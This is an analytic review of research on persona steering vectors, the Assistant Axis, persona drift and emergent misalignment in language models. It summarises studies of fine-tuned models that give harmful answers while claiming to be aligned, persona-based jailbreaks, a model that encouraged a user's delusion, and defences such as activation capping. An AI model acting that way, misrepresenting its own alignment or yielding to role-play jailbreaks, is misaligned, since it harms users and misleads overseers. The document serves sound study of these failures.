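These are very good fits for a formula with four constants, but the test is easier than it sounds. Most of the steering strengths Bigelow and colleagues tried lie between −1 and 1 at intervals of 0.1, so the formula often has to interpolate between nearby strengths it was fitted to. Many of the averages are also close to 1, and any curve that levels off there would fit them. A harder test of additivity would estimate the effect of steering with no examples and the effect of examples with no steering, then predict all the combinations from those two curves. The good fit to permuted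 sentiment labels suggests that the formula describes learning from examples in general rather than anything specific to characters.

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only binary concepts and one way of making steering vectors. They also acknowledge that steering usually works at only one layer or a few (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B) and has no clear effect at the others. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect on behaviour, either because that model represents the concept differently or because the vectors failed to capture it.

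The formula also holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B the usable range was about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilism datasets. Beyond some strength the answers drift towards 50–50, even after many examples. If steering kept adding to the log-odds, the answers would approach certainty instead.

They also note that the formula fits averages better than individual contexts. This matters because an average of logistic curves has a different slope from the individual curves. Suppose the log-odds of a matching answer are −4 for one question and +4 for another, so the average probability is 50%. Steering that adds 2 to both log-odds raises the average to only 56%. A single curve fitted to the averages would imply that steering added only 0.23. The constant $a$ from such a fit may therefore differ from what steering adds in any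 real conversation.

Steering also affects inputs differently, whereas the derivation predicts the same shift for every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined difference-of-means steering on 36 datasets of model-written questions and found that some samples move against the intended direction. This is more common when the two sets of activations overlap heavily along the steering direction.

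### Whether the classifier reads the model's belief

The derivation assumes that the output of a logistic classifier is the model's own belief. The classifier estimates which of two sets of texts an activation came from, and it could do this equally well for texts with many commas and texts with few. A classifier can also extract a quantity that the network does not use to choose its words. The assumption therefore needs its own evidence, though it is reasonable given that researchers have read posterior probabilities out of small transformers trained on artificial data.

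The fit cannot supply that evidence, because it relates the answers to the steering strength and the number of examples and does not use the projection. If the projection is the log-odds, then examples must raise it by a predictable amount. In the worked example, 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds, the same as steering with $m = 2$, so both should move the activation equally far along the direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes a similar check for vectors that carry a task. The check rescales the vector to the size of the change that correct examples cause, compared with shuffled ones, and tests whether steering still works at that size.

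In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this view directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate how happy, sad or angry the story was. They then trained linear classifiers to predict these ratings from the model's activations on the story text, before any question about emotion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error on new stories was 0.09. A linear readout of the activations can therefore predict the model's later ratings, though these ratings concern the emotion of a story rather than the character the model is playing.

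Adding the classifier's own weights to the activations at a single layer, however, hardly changed the ratings, because later layers corrected the intervention. Changing the ratings this way required steering seven layers at once, whereas a difference-of-means vector worked at one layer. The direction that predicts the rating well is therefore not the one that changes it most easily, but the derivation uses one direction for both. Steering towards sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings, which should not happen if the concepts are independent and their directions are at right angles.

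Even a steering vector that works perfectly would not show which projection measures the log-odds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for two models and five traits, that researchers can add orthogonal components to a steering vector without changing its effect on behaviour. If two vectors $d$ and $d + e$ steer a model equally well, the same activation will generally have different projections on them, and the steering results give no reason to treat one projection rather than the other as the log-odds.

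There is also some doubt that activations vary along a straight line. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the true mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for 300 towards those for 700 could bring the predictions to a mean of 500, but it made them much too spread out. Steering along the curve largely avoided this. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, which may be why the additive formula works for moderate steering and fails for strong steering.

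### Steering followed by new evidence

A changed prior should combine with later evidence according to Bayes' rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with coin tosses, for which an ideal observer's answer is known exactly. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on records with 75% heads and on records with 25% heads.

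Adding this vector at every token shifted the log-odds of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B the shift stayed constant as new tosses arrived, as the additive formula requires. This is independent support for the formula in the model that Bigelow and colleagues mainly used. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the shift grew with the number of new tosses. In Qwen3-8B the vector did not change the prediction until new tosses arrived, and then it shifted the log-odds by between 1.0 and 2.3.

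Li and colleagues also added the vector once, to the last few tokens of a record of sixteen tosses, and showed the model sixteen more. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reproduced nearly the full difference between the two kinds of record, but at most 12% of the effect remained after the new tosses, compared with 42% of the difference between real records. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24% of the steered effect remained, compared with 43% for real records. An equally long neutral passage about a library did not remove the effect in either model, so the new tosses must have removed it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the effect of steering at sixteen tokens lasted at least as well as that of a real record, with 40% remaining compared with 29%.

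In the two smaller models, steering resembles a lasting change of prior only if the vector is applied at every token. Li and colleagues suggest that these models re-estimate the evidence from the text each time instead of keeping a running count. Applying the vector once adds nothing to that text, and the next observations outweigh its effect.

The steered models also gave inconsistent answers. Li and colleagues read the models' prediction for the next toss and also asked them for the expected number of heads in the next 100. In Qwen3-8B, this estimate differed by 21 heads between real records with 75% heads and those with 25%. Steering in opposite directions changed it by at most 5, even though it changed the next-toss prediction about as much as the real records did. If steering had changed one underlying belief, both answers should have changed.

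In a choice between two fixed characters, the log-odds contain everything the past contributes to later predictions. For a coin of unknown bias, the current prediction is not enough to determine how the next toss should change it. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty give the same prediction, but the next toss should change the first much more than the second. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues also requires more than the current log-odds. With the constants used above, a model steered with $m = 3$ and shown no examples is at even odds, and so is an unsteered model after 36 examples. If each is then shown 28 more examples, the log-odds of the first rise by 5.3 (to a probability above 99%) and those of the second rise by 2 (to 88%). Their log-odds were equal, so something else about their state must differ. The discount on later examples makes the formula fit, but it also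 means that a single log-odds reading could not be enough to predict how the model will respond to further examples.

A description of the character in the system prompt is another kind of context. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering shifted a model's answers on a forced-choice personality test, but that the effect disappeared once the system prompt described an extrovert. The description and the steering may still have additive effects on the log-odds. If the description adds 8 to log-odds that started at zero, the probability is 99.97%, and steering that subtracts 2 lowers it only to 99.75%. Researchers would have to compare the log-odds, not just the chosen answers, to tell whether the description cancelled the effect of steering or only hid it.

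### What a yes-or-no answer can identify

The fit treats the probability of a matching answer as the weight of the character. This is more plausible at the top of the scale, because Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the model to match the persona nearly 100% of the time after enough examples. The error can be large at the bottom of the scale, where someone would look for the early signs of a bad character. Suppose the villain always gives the matching answer and the Assistant gives it 5% of the time. If 6% of answers match, the villain's weight is about 1%, with log-odds of −4.5, but the fit would put the log-odds at −2.8. If steering then raises the share of matching answers to 10%, the villain's log-odds rise by 1.65, but the fit would show a rise of 0.55.

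More fundamentally, the answers don't show whether there are two characters. Suppose the model runs only one, and steering and examples make that character more willing to endorse callous statements. If each unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds of a matching answer, every probability in the crossover table stays the same. No amount of this kind of yes-or-no data can distinguish the one-character description from the two-character one, because both assign the same probability to every answer.

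The logistic shape doesn't support this view either, because the network's last step produces it anyway. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores, so anything that adds a constant to that difference gives a logistic curve. In a simplified model, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor. The balance of "yes" and "no" in the datasets does rule out the simplest alternative, a uniform push towards "yes". The steering has to interact with what the statement says, but a change in one character's attitudes would do that just as well as a change of character.

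Steering can change a model's answers greatly while the character stays the same. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered with a direction that tracks which of two tasks the Assistant prefers. On average across six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time under the strongest steering away from it and towards the alternative, and about 95% of the time under equally strong steering the other way, a difference of nearly 6 in the log-odds. All six personas responded to the same vector. In open-ended replies, it sometimes made the evil persona seem more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, so it was not replacing them with some other character.

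Several answers from one conversation would help, just as ten tosses can distinguish a fair coin from a coin chosen at random from a pair, one two-headed and the other two-tailed. The contrast will be weaker here because each answer becomes part of the context and makes similar answers more likely. Free text offers more to compare, since a villain and an unusually callous Assistant would differ in many ways besides their answers to these questions.

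## The view that activation is a position in a space of traits

A villain and an unusually callous Assistant can give the same yes-or-no answers, so it is hard to interpret those answers as the probability of a villain. This problem does not arise if the projection on a persona direction is simply a coordinate in a space of traits. A model with a middling projection may then be running a single character that lies between two others, just as a ship at 45 degrees north is at a single place between the equator and the North Pole.

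*Persona Cartography* (2026) explicitly treats personas as positions in a space of behavioural traits. Its axes are the Big Five scales from personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It moves models along these axes by training small additions to their weights. Lu and colleagues instead made a map from activations, without choosing the axes beforehand.

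### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They counted a response as full role-play if the model took on the role without mentioning that it was an AI, and as partial role-play if it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. Each role vector was an average over at least ten responses, and they obtained between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

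Lu and colleagues then ran principal component analysis on the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Although the activations have thousands of entries, four components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The researchers call the space that these components span "persona space".

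The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The three models order the roles along it similarly, with every pairwise correlation above 0.92. The second component is similar in Qwen and Llama (a correlation of 0.89), where it runs from collective beings such as a hive to individuals such as a teenager. Gemma's second component is different. The third component varies more between models.

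The default Assistant lies 3% of the range from one end of the first component. On the other nine of the top ten components, it lies between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the Assistant. The Assistant Axis, which they calculate separately as a difference of means, points in roughly the same direction (the cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means the same direction).

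The Assistant's intermediate positions show that a coordinate need not be a weight. In Qwen and Llama, the Assistant lies somewhere between a hive and a teenager on the second component. This position describes a character that is neither very collective nor very much like a teenager, and it doesn't imply that the hive and the teenager are competing for control of the model.

The components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations on 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest concerns content and syntax. The axes also depend on the data analysed. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) started from more than 380 traits on which volunteers had rated fictional characters, and found that two components, social warmth and intellectual competence, captured much of the variance inside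 a model. "Similarity to the Assistant" may be the first component in Lu and colleagues' analysis partly because their list includes so many characters such as ghosts, hives and leviathans.

A middle position may also correspond to no character at all. According to *PersonaManifold* (2026), the region personas occupy may be curved, in which case the midpoint of a straight line between two personas can fall outside it. The paper proposes steering along a path through neighbouring personas instead. Lu and colleagues themselves think a single straight direction is probably the wrong description of the Assistant.

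### Steering along the Assistant Axis

If the axis gives the model's position relative to the Assistant, steering away from the Assistant should make other characters easier to adopt. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles that resemble the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually accept these roles but still say they are AI systems. After moderate steering away from the Assistant, Qwen claimed it was born in São Paulo when playing an economist, and introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience, when playing a debugger.

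Steering moved the three models to different places. Qwen mostly invented human lives for itself, Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted both about equally often. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to a theatrical, mystical style. When Gemma was playing a judge and was asked who it was, it replied that it was the gavel and the scale of justice. If steering only raised the weight of the lawyer or judge in the prompt, strong steering should produce a very convincing lawyer or judge. Movement through persona space explains the mystical style more easily, because steering pushes the model away from the Assistant and towards the average of all the other roles, many of which are fantastical. The style could also be a side effect of pushing activations far outside their normal range.

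These results do not rule out the view that activation measures a character's weight, because Lu and colleagues report them as the fraction of responses in each category. If activation is a weight in a mixture of characters, steering would raise the fraction of responses that come from another character. If it is a position in a space of traits, steering would shift every response slightly, but a judge that has to choose a category could turn this gradual shift into a rising fraction too.

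Steering towards the Assistant also made the models safer. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. These succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received the request alone. Steering reduced the success rate significantly, mostly because the model redirected the request to something harmless.

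The axis seems to have existed in some form before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered pre-trained models with it and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to", the models described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and described a spiritual purpose less often. The Assistant end of the axis therefore represents more than the chatbot character that post-training produces.

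### How the reading moves in conversation

Lu and colleagues use the term persona drift for a model's movement away from its default character during a conversation. To study it, they had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The projection stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help. In all three models, it fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

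Some of the fall in the projection may come from the subject of the conversation, since conversations about grief and software use very different words. An Assistant that writes about grief in its normal voice might have a lower projection without having changed character.

A stable projection over 15 turns also doesn't guarantee stable behaviour in longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at 12 points in a recorded coding session of 1,242 turns and found that drift was common but varied greatly between models. The average change ranged from a slight shift towards the Assistant's usual manner to a loss of 0.83 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The study measured drift in the models' replies, not on the Assistant Axis.

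Knowing what causes the movements helps show what the projection measures. Lu and colleagues represented 15,000 user messages as vectors that capture their meaning, then used these vectors to predict the projection of the model's next response. The vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in its change since the previous response.

If the projection were accumulated log-odds, each message would add evidence to the total, so its content should predict the change in the projection better than the level. If the projection is a position that the model computes anew for each reply, the latest message should predict the level. The latest message does predict the level better than the change, which favours a position, but not decisively. Messages in the same conversation resemble one another, so the latest one also carries information about the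 earlier ones. The model's own replies would also count as evidence, and a model that assigns some probability to characters changing mid-conversation should give old evidence less weight.

In one recorded conversation, the user tells Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. The projection starts far from the Assistant. It falls when the user asks about the broker's background and rises when the user asks for ordinary explanations, until it is back in the Assistant's range. Qwen then refuses a request for a fake passport in half of the sampled continuations, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. Two equally weighted characters would produce this result if only one of them refused, but so would a single character who was equally likely to refuse or comply.

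### Predicting and preventing harmful answers

To test whether drift makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests. The correlation between the projection on the opening turn and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. Harmful answers were very rare at the Assistant end. At the other end, the rate depended on the role, as expected, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant. The projection is therefore better at showing that a model is probably behaving like the Assistant than at identifying which character it has adopted instead.

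Lu and colleagues also tested whether keeping the projection high prevents harm. They used a method called activation capping, which changes the activation $h$ only if its projection on the axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, capping adds 1.5 units of $v$. If the projection is already 3, nothing changes. Setting the threshold close to the Assistant's average and capping at eight layers in Qwen or sixteen in Llama reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not decline. In one replayed conversation, a simulated user becomes convinced that Qwen is awakening. The original model encourages the delusion, while the capped model hedges and suggests healthier behaviour.

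So the model's position affects at least some of its behaviour. But a model can move along the axis without the movement causing the behaviour that accompanies it. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B under four conditions. All four shifted the model away from the Assistant, yet capping with Lu and colleagues' published settings did not affect the model's endorsement of the claims under study.

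### Adding and subtracting traits

If traits are coordinates in a space, adding the vectors for outgoingness and compassion should produce a character who is both outgoing and compassionate. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this with ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five scale. Each vector is the model's mean activation when answering under prompts that encouraged the trait, minus its mean activation under prompts that suppressed it.

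They steered with different multiples of each vector, and a language model scored the replies for the trait from 0 to 100.

| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The same steering strength changes some traits much more than others. The dependable score is already close to its maximum without steering. Steering also does little to make the model self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its safety training. They also had the steered models respond to scenarios based on a standard personality questionnaire. For most traits, the correlation between steering strength and questionnaire score was above 0.9, which they take to confirm strong linearity. But a correlation of this size is weak evidence for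 a straight line, because the nervous scores in the table rise by 6, then 33, then 51, and their correlation with steering strength is still 0.95.

As expected, adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors gave high questionnaire scores for both extraversion and agreeableness, and subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. Coordinates for two traits can rise together, whereas a larger share for an outgoing character would leave less for a compassionate one. However, average scores do not show whether both traits appeared in the same reply. Both averages could also rise, though by less, if the model were outgoing in half of its replies and compassionate in the other half.

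The axes are not fully independent either. Feng and colleagues found that the nervous and careless vectors point partly in the same direction, perhaps because nervous people in the training text are often inattentive too. Their vectors work well, with a mean score of 9.60 on a personality benchmark against 9.61 for fine-tuning, but a mixture of many characters could respond to the same arithmetic. In such a mixture, steering toward nervousness would give more weight to nervous characters who are also careless.

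### What remains of the Assistant in role-play

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against the view that a character's reading is its share of a mixture, which implies that a model that fully adopts a role should have little of the Assistant left. They compared three settings in Gemma-3-4B: the default Assistant, stories with characters in them, and role-play as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. Across 42,500 samples, they recorded which sparse-autoencoder latents were active at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They kept the latents that were often active, differed between settings and persisted when the wording changed, then steered with each one to see its effect.

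Some of these latents made other speakers behave like the Assistant, for example by comforting the user or asking whether they could help. On average, these trait latents were active in 82% of the Assistant samples and 57% of the role-play samples, but in at most about 2% of the story samples. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for each of the five speakers, including the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and concepts, most of which appear in later layers. The main results held in Llama-3.1-8B with a separately trained autoencoder.

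This fits a suggestion in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on persona vectors, that personas largely share the same machinery and persona vectors adjust how it operates. But it might also fit a mixture whose components naturally have features in common, such as "the Assistant" and "the Assistant playing a janitor". A janitor direction would then measure the weight of a performance by the Assistant, not of an independent janitor.

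The contrast with stories is less informative than it looks. A story has no user for its characters to comfort, so those latents would activate little even if the Assistant were still present in some sense. The story characters also differed from the four in the role-play setting, and every response was only 50 tokens long.

Danilov and colleagues found other latents that separate the detached Assistant from a model that is immersed in a character. One was active in only 7.7% of the Assistant samples but in 91% to 100% of the role-play samples, depending on the character. When active, it averaged 51.5 for the Assistant and between 55 and 70 for the four characters. Its mean over all Assistant samples, 3.9, therefore mostly reflects the share of samples in which it was active, and no individual conversation has a reading near 3.9. The autoencoder's cut-off could exaggerate this all-or-nothing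 pattern.

A second latent was more graded. It was active in 45% of the samples for the teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's, and in at least 97.5% for the other role-played characters. It was rarely active for the Assistant, and when it was, it was much weaker than in role-play.

In a small experiment, strongly emotional conversations sometimes activated these latents without any request for role-play. Gemma's second latent rose at once and stayed at about 72% of its role-play average. The corresponding latent in Llama started at zero and reached its role-play average by the fourth turn. Danilov and colleagues relate this to drift along the Assistant Axis. In three of the Llama conversations, however, the model kept repeating safety refusals, so high activation did not always produce theatrical behaviour.

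### How a coordinate can carry a weight

*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes drift in the opposite direction, from a requested character back to the Assistant. In its account, the model first gathers clues about the character, then combines them into a stable intention, and finally turns that intention into words. Drift often happens when the requested personality is present but too weak to override the default behaviour. Strengthening the character signal during generation makes the character more consistent.

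This sounds like two characters with competing weights. The model could equally well be adding a short character vector to a strong default and ending up at a position near the Assistant. Strengthening the signal would work in both cases.

Defenders of the log-odds view can go further and argue that a coordinate may also carry a weight. Suppose each character $k$ has a position $x_k$ on an axis, the model is at $h$, and the weight of each character falls with its squared distance from the model:

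$$w_k(h) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(h-x_k)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ sets how quickly the weight falls. For any two characters $j$ and $k$, the squares of $h$ cancel, and

$$\log\frac{w_j(h)}{w_k(h)} = \frac{x_j-x_k}{s^2}\left(h-\frac{x_j+x_k}{2}\right)$$

The log-odds between two characters are then exactly linear in the coordinate. For example, a ghost could be at 0, a novelist at 5 and the Assistant at 10, with $s^2 = 5$.

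| Position | Ghost | Novelist | Assistant | Log-odds, Assistant against ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.005% or less | −10 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 61.8% | 0.7% | −4 |
| 5 | 7% | 86% | 7% | 0 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 61.8% | 37.5% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.005% or less | 7.6% | 92.4% | 10 |

Each one-unit step adds 2 to the log-odds of the Assistant against the ghost. At the midpoint the two have equal weight, but the model gives most of the weight to the novelist. Someone who knew only about the ghost and the Assistant would wrongly conclude that each had a weight of one half.

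Bigelow and colleagues, however, compare a character with everything else, and in this example the log-odds for that comparison do not rise linearly with position. The log-odds of the Assistant against the other two combined rise by about 1.7 per unit between positions 0 and 3, but by only about 1.0 per unit between 5 and 10. The additive formula would be exact only if there were a single rival.

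The example also rests on the assumption that the weights exist. The coordinate would measure them only if a model at position 7 wrote like the novelist in about 62% of its conversations and like the Assistant in nearly all the rest. If the model wrote as the same slightly literary Assistant every time, the coordinate would describe that character accurately but would not measure a weight.

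## The view that no single character is being weighted

A third view is that training on bad data may change several separate dispositions, such as a readiness to give dangerous advice and a readiness to admit to bad intentions, and may also alter the characters themselves. There would then be no fixed villain whose weight a projection could measure. Reading a projection as log-odds or as a position instead assumes that the characters stay the same, and that fine-tuning only makes the model more likely to produce a villain or moves it closer to one.

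### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning makes a model play a malicious character, the model should also play that character when it talks about itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of six bad datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports advice, insecure code, harmful legal data, and harmful security data. Each copy answered 350 questions ten times each, on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and another language model rated the answers for harm. In a separate test of 150 items, each copy read descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and chose the one it resembled more. Its answer to each item was its majority choice over ten runs.

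The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials, and at least one of their ten answers was harmful for 87% to 93% of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, security and legal data never chose the misaligned description, but they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively. Weckauff and colleagues call the models that identify as misaligned "coherent-persona" models, and those that give harmful answers but identify as aligned "inverted-persona" models.

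They also showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The original Qwen had written the alternatives so that each pair had one harmful answer and one safe one. The financial, sports and medical models chose their own most harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but chose their own safe answers no more often than chance. The insecure-code model chose 97% of its own safe answers and 14% of its most harmful ones, and the security and legal models followed the same pattern.

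A model that always picked the harmful text would get these results without recognising its own writing, because it would claim all of its harmful answers and none of its safe ones. The test is therefore better understood as another way of asking the model what kind of AI it is. The answers agree with the choice between descriptions, which makes it less likely that the inverted-persona models were just reacting to incidental wording in those descriptions.

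### Why one weight cannot produce both groups

Suppose every fine-tuned model is a mixture of the same villain and the same Assistant, differing only in the villain's prior weight. A given context then adds the same log-likelihood ratio to the villain's log-odds in every model, because the models share their components. A question about stereotypes and a question about the model's own nature may shift the villain's weight by very different amounts, but neither can change how the models rank by that weight. If the villain is more likely than the Assistant both to give harmful answers and to call itself misaligned, a more harmful model must also call itself misaligned at least as often. The security model breaks this rule because it gave harmful answers to more questions than any coherent-persona model did but never identified as misaligned.

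The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A question counts if at least one of its ten answers is harmful, while the choice between descriptions is decided by majority. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, 65% of questions would produce at least one harmful answer ($1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$), but a villain with a weight of 10% would hardly ever win a majority. The insecure-code model could therefore be an ordinary mixture with a small villain weight. This explanation doesn't work for the security and legal models, because the coherent-persona models were scored the same way and came out about as harmful.

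The inverted-persona models' self-descriptions did change, though not enough to alter their answers in a forced choice. When asked in four ways to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they averaged between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen.

An earlier experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a similar number but led to a different conclusion. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the model on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained them again on correct data. Across 15 models, the correlation between measured harmfulness and self-assessed misalignment was 0.79, and they concluded that self-assessment tracks a model's actual alignment. Their insecure-code models rated themselves 0.36 on average,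 within the range of the inverted-persona models, though this figure averages six pairs of traits and the Qwen figures cover only one.

Behaviour and self-description did not always change together in GPT-4.1 either. After retraining on correct trivia answers, self-assessed misalignment fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

Weckauff and colleagues repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 70B and found the same two groups, less sharply divided. The financial, sports and medical models chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time. The insecure-code, security and legal models chose the aligned one 99%, 90% and 86% of the time. These last three were less harmful than their Qwen counterparts and rated themselves as more misaligned, so their self-descriptions matched their behavior more closely.

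### Harm and self-description inside the network

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting the traits behind self-description. To look for this separation, they computed two difference-of-means directions in each model. The harm direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and the self-assessment direction separates replies in which the model rates itself as misaligned from replies in which it rates itself as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Classifiers trained to detect harmful answers also did not reliably detect self-reported misalignment, and vice versa.

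This preliminary result fits the idea of separate dispositions, but it cannot explain why some models are inverted, because the two directions are just as close to right angles in the coherent-persona models, where harm and self-description go together. The directions also come from different kinds of text, one from full answers to questions and the other from ratings and choices between labels. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The finding does at least mean that a projection on the harm direction would be a poor guide to how the model describes itself, whereas the weight of one villain should determine both harm and self-description.

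Two studies compared the directions in which different bad datasets push a model. Weckauff and colleagues found fairly similar harm directions in models from different groups, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between the medical model and the legal and security models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between advice and code. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

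They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If training on either dataset increased the weight of the same villain, and each direction measured that weight, removing either direction should have reduced misalignment. The increase is hard to reconcile with a single villain direction, although the result comes from one pair of datasets in one model.

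The format of the data explains part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, the new misalignment direction in a Qwen model had an average similarity of only 0.46 to the original. Across their models and datasets, changing advice to code or code to advice roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. A direction labelled "misaligned" may therefore partly represent the format of the training examples.

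They also argue that fine-tuning does not produce a general evil persona because its effects depend on the prompt. In four models trained on insecure code, answers were more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's activations (an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil). When an evil system prompt caused the bad behaviour, the average correlation was only −0.08. But that average combines opposite results, from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, and Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was almost the same, at −0.65. The villain's weight in a mixture can also depend on the context, so uneven behaviour is weaker evidence against a mixture than the failed removal is.

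### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that emergent misalignment involves the deterioration of a language model's "persona model", the internal machinery it uses to represent characters, tell them apart and act them out. They call this persona-model collapse and contrast it with reweighting, in which the Assistant shifts towards a darker character while the model's repertoire of characters stays intact.

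The experiment used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. One copy of each was fine-tuned on insecure code and another on secure code as a control. Every version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and each character answered 30 questions about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. This gave about 30,000 answers per version.

Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at one end of the scale. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The other three models also moved towards the ends of the scale. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's share rose similarly after training on insecure code, from 30% to 60%, but the secure-code copy's share was 27%.

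Characters also became less consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the average standard deviation over the ten repeats. It fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so the spread became roughly 4 and 2.5 times as large, respectively. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, but insecure code caused larger jumps. Repeated answers that disagreed usually differed by a single point after secure code, while about half or more of the disagreements after insecure code covered at least two points.

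Costa and Vicente tested whether the damaged models had just become worse at following instructions. They gave the original, secure-code and insecure-code versions of GPT-4o a shuffled table that paired the letters A to F with the numbers 0 to 5, and asked for the number belonging to one letter. Each version answered correctly all 300 times. This rules out a general failure to return the requested number, but looking up a number is much easier than judging a moral question in character. None of the four insecure-code models showed a statistically detectable loss on a test of general knowledge.

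The answers also exaggerate changes in the underlying probabilities. Costa and Vicente sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to sum to one. If a character gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, sampling at this temperature returns a 4 about 98% of the time, and swapping the two probabilities makes it return a 5 just as often. A moderate shift in the model can therefore look like a complete change of opinion, and the proportions of sampled answers cannot serve as mixture weights.

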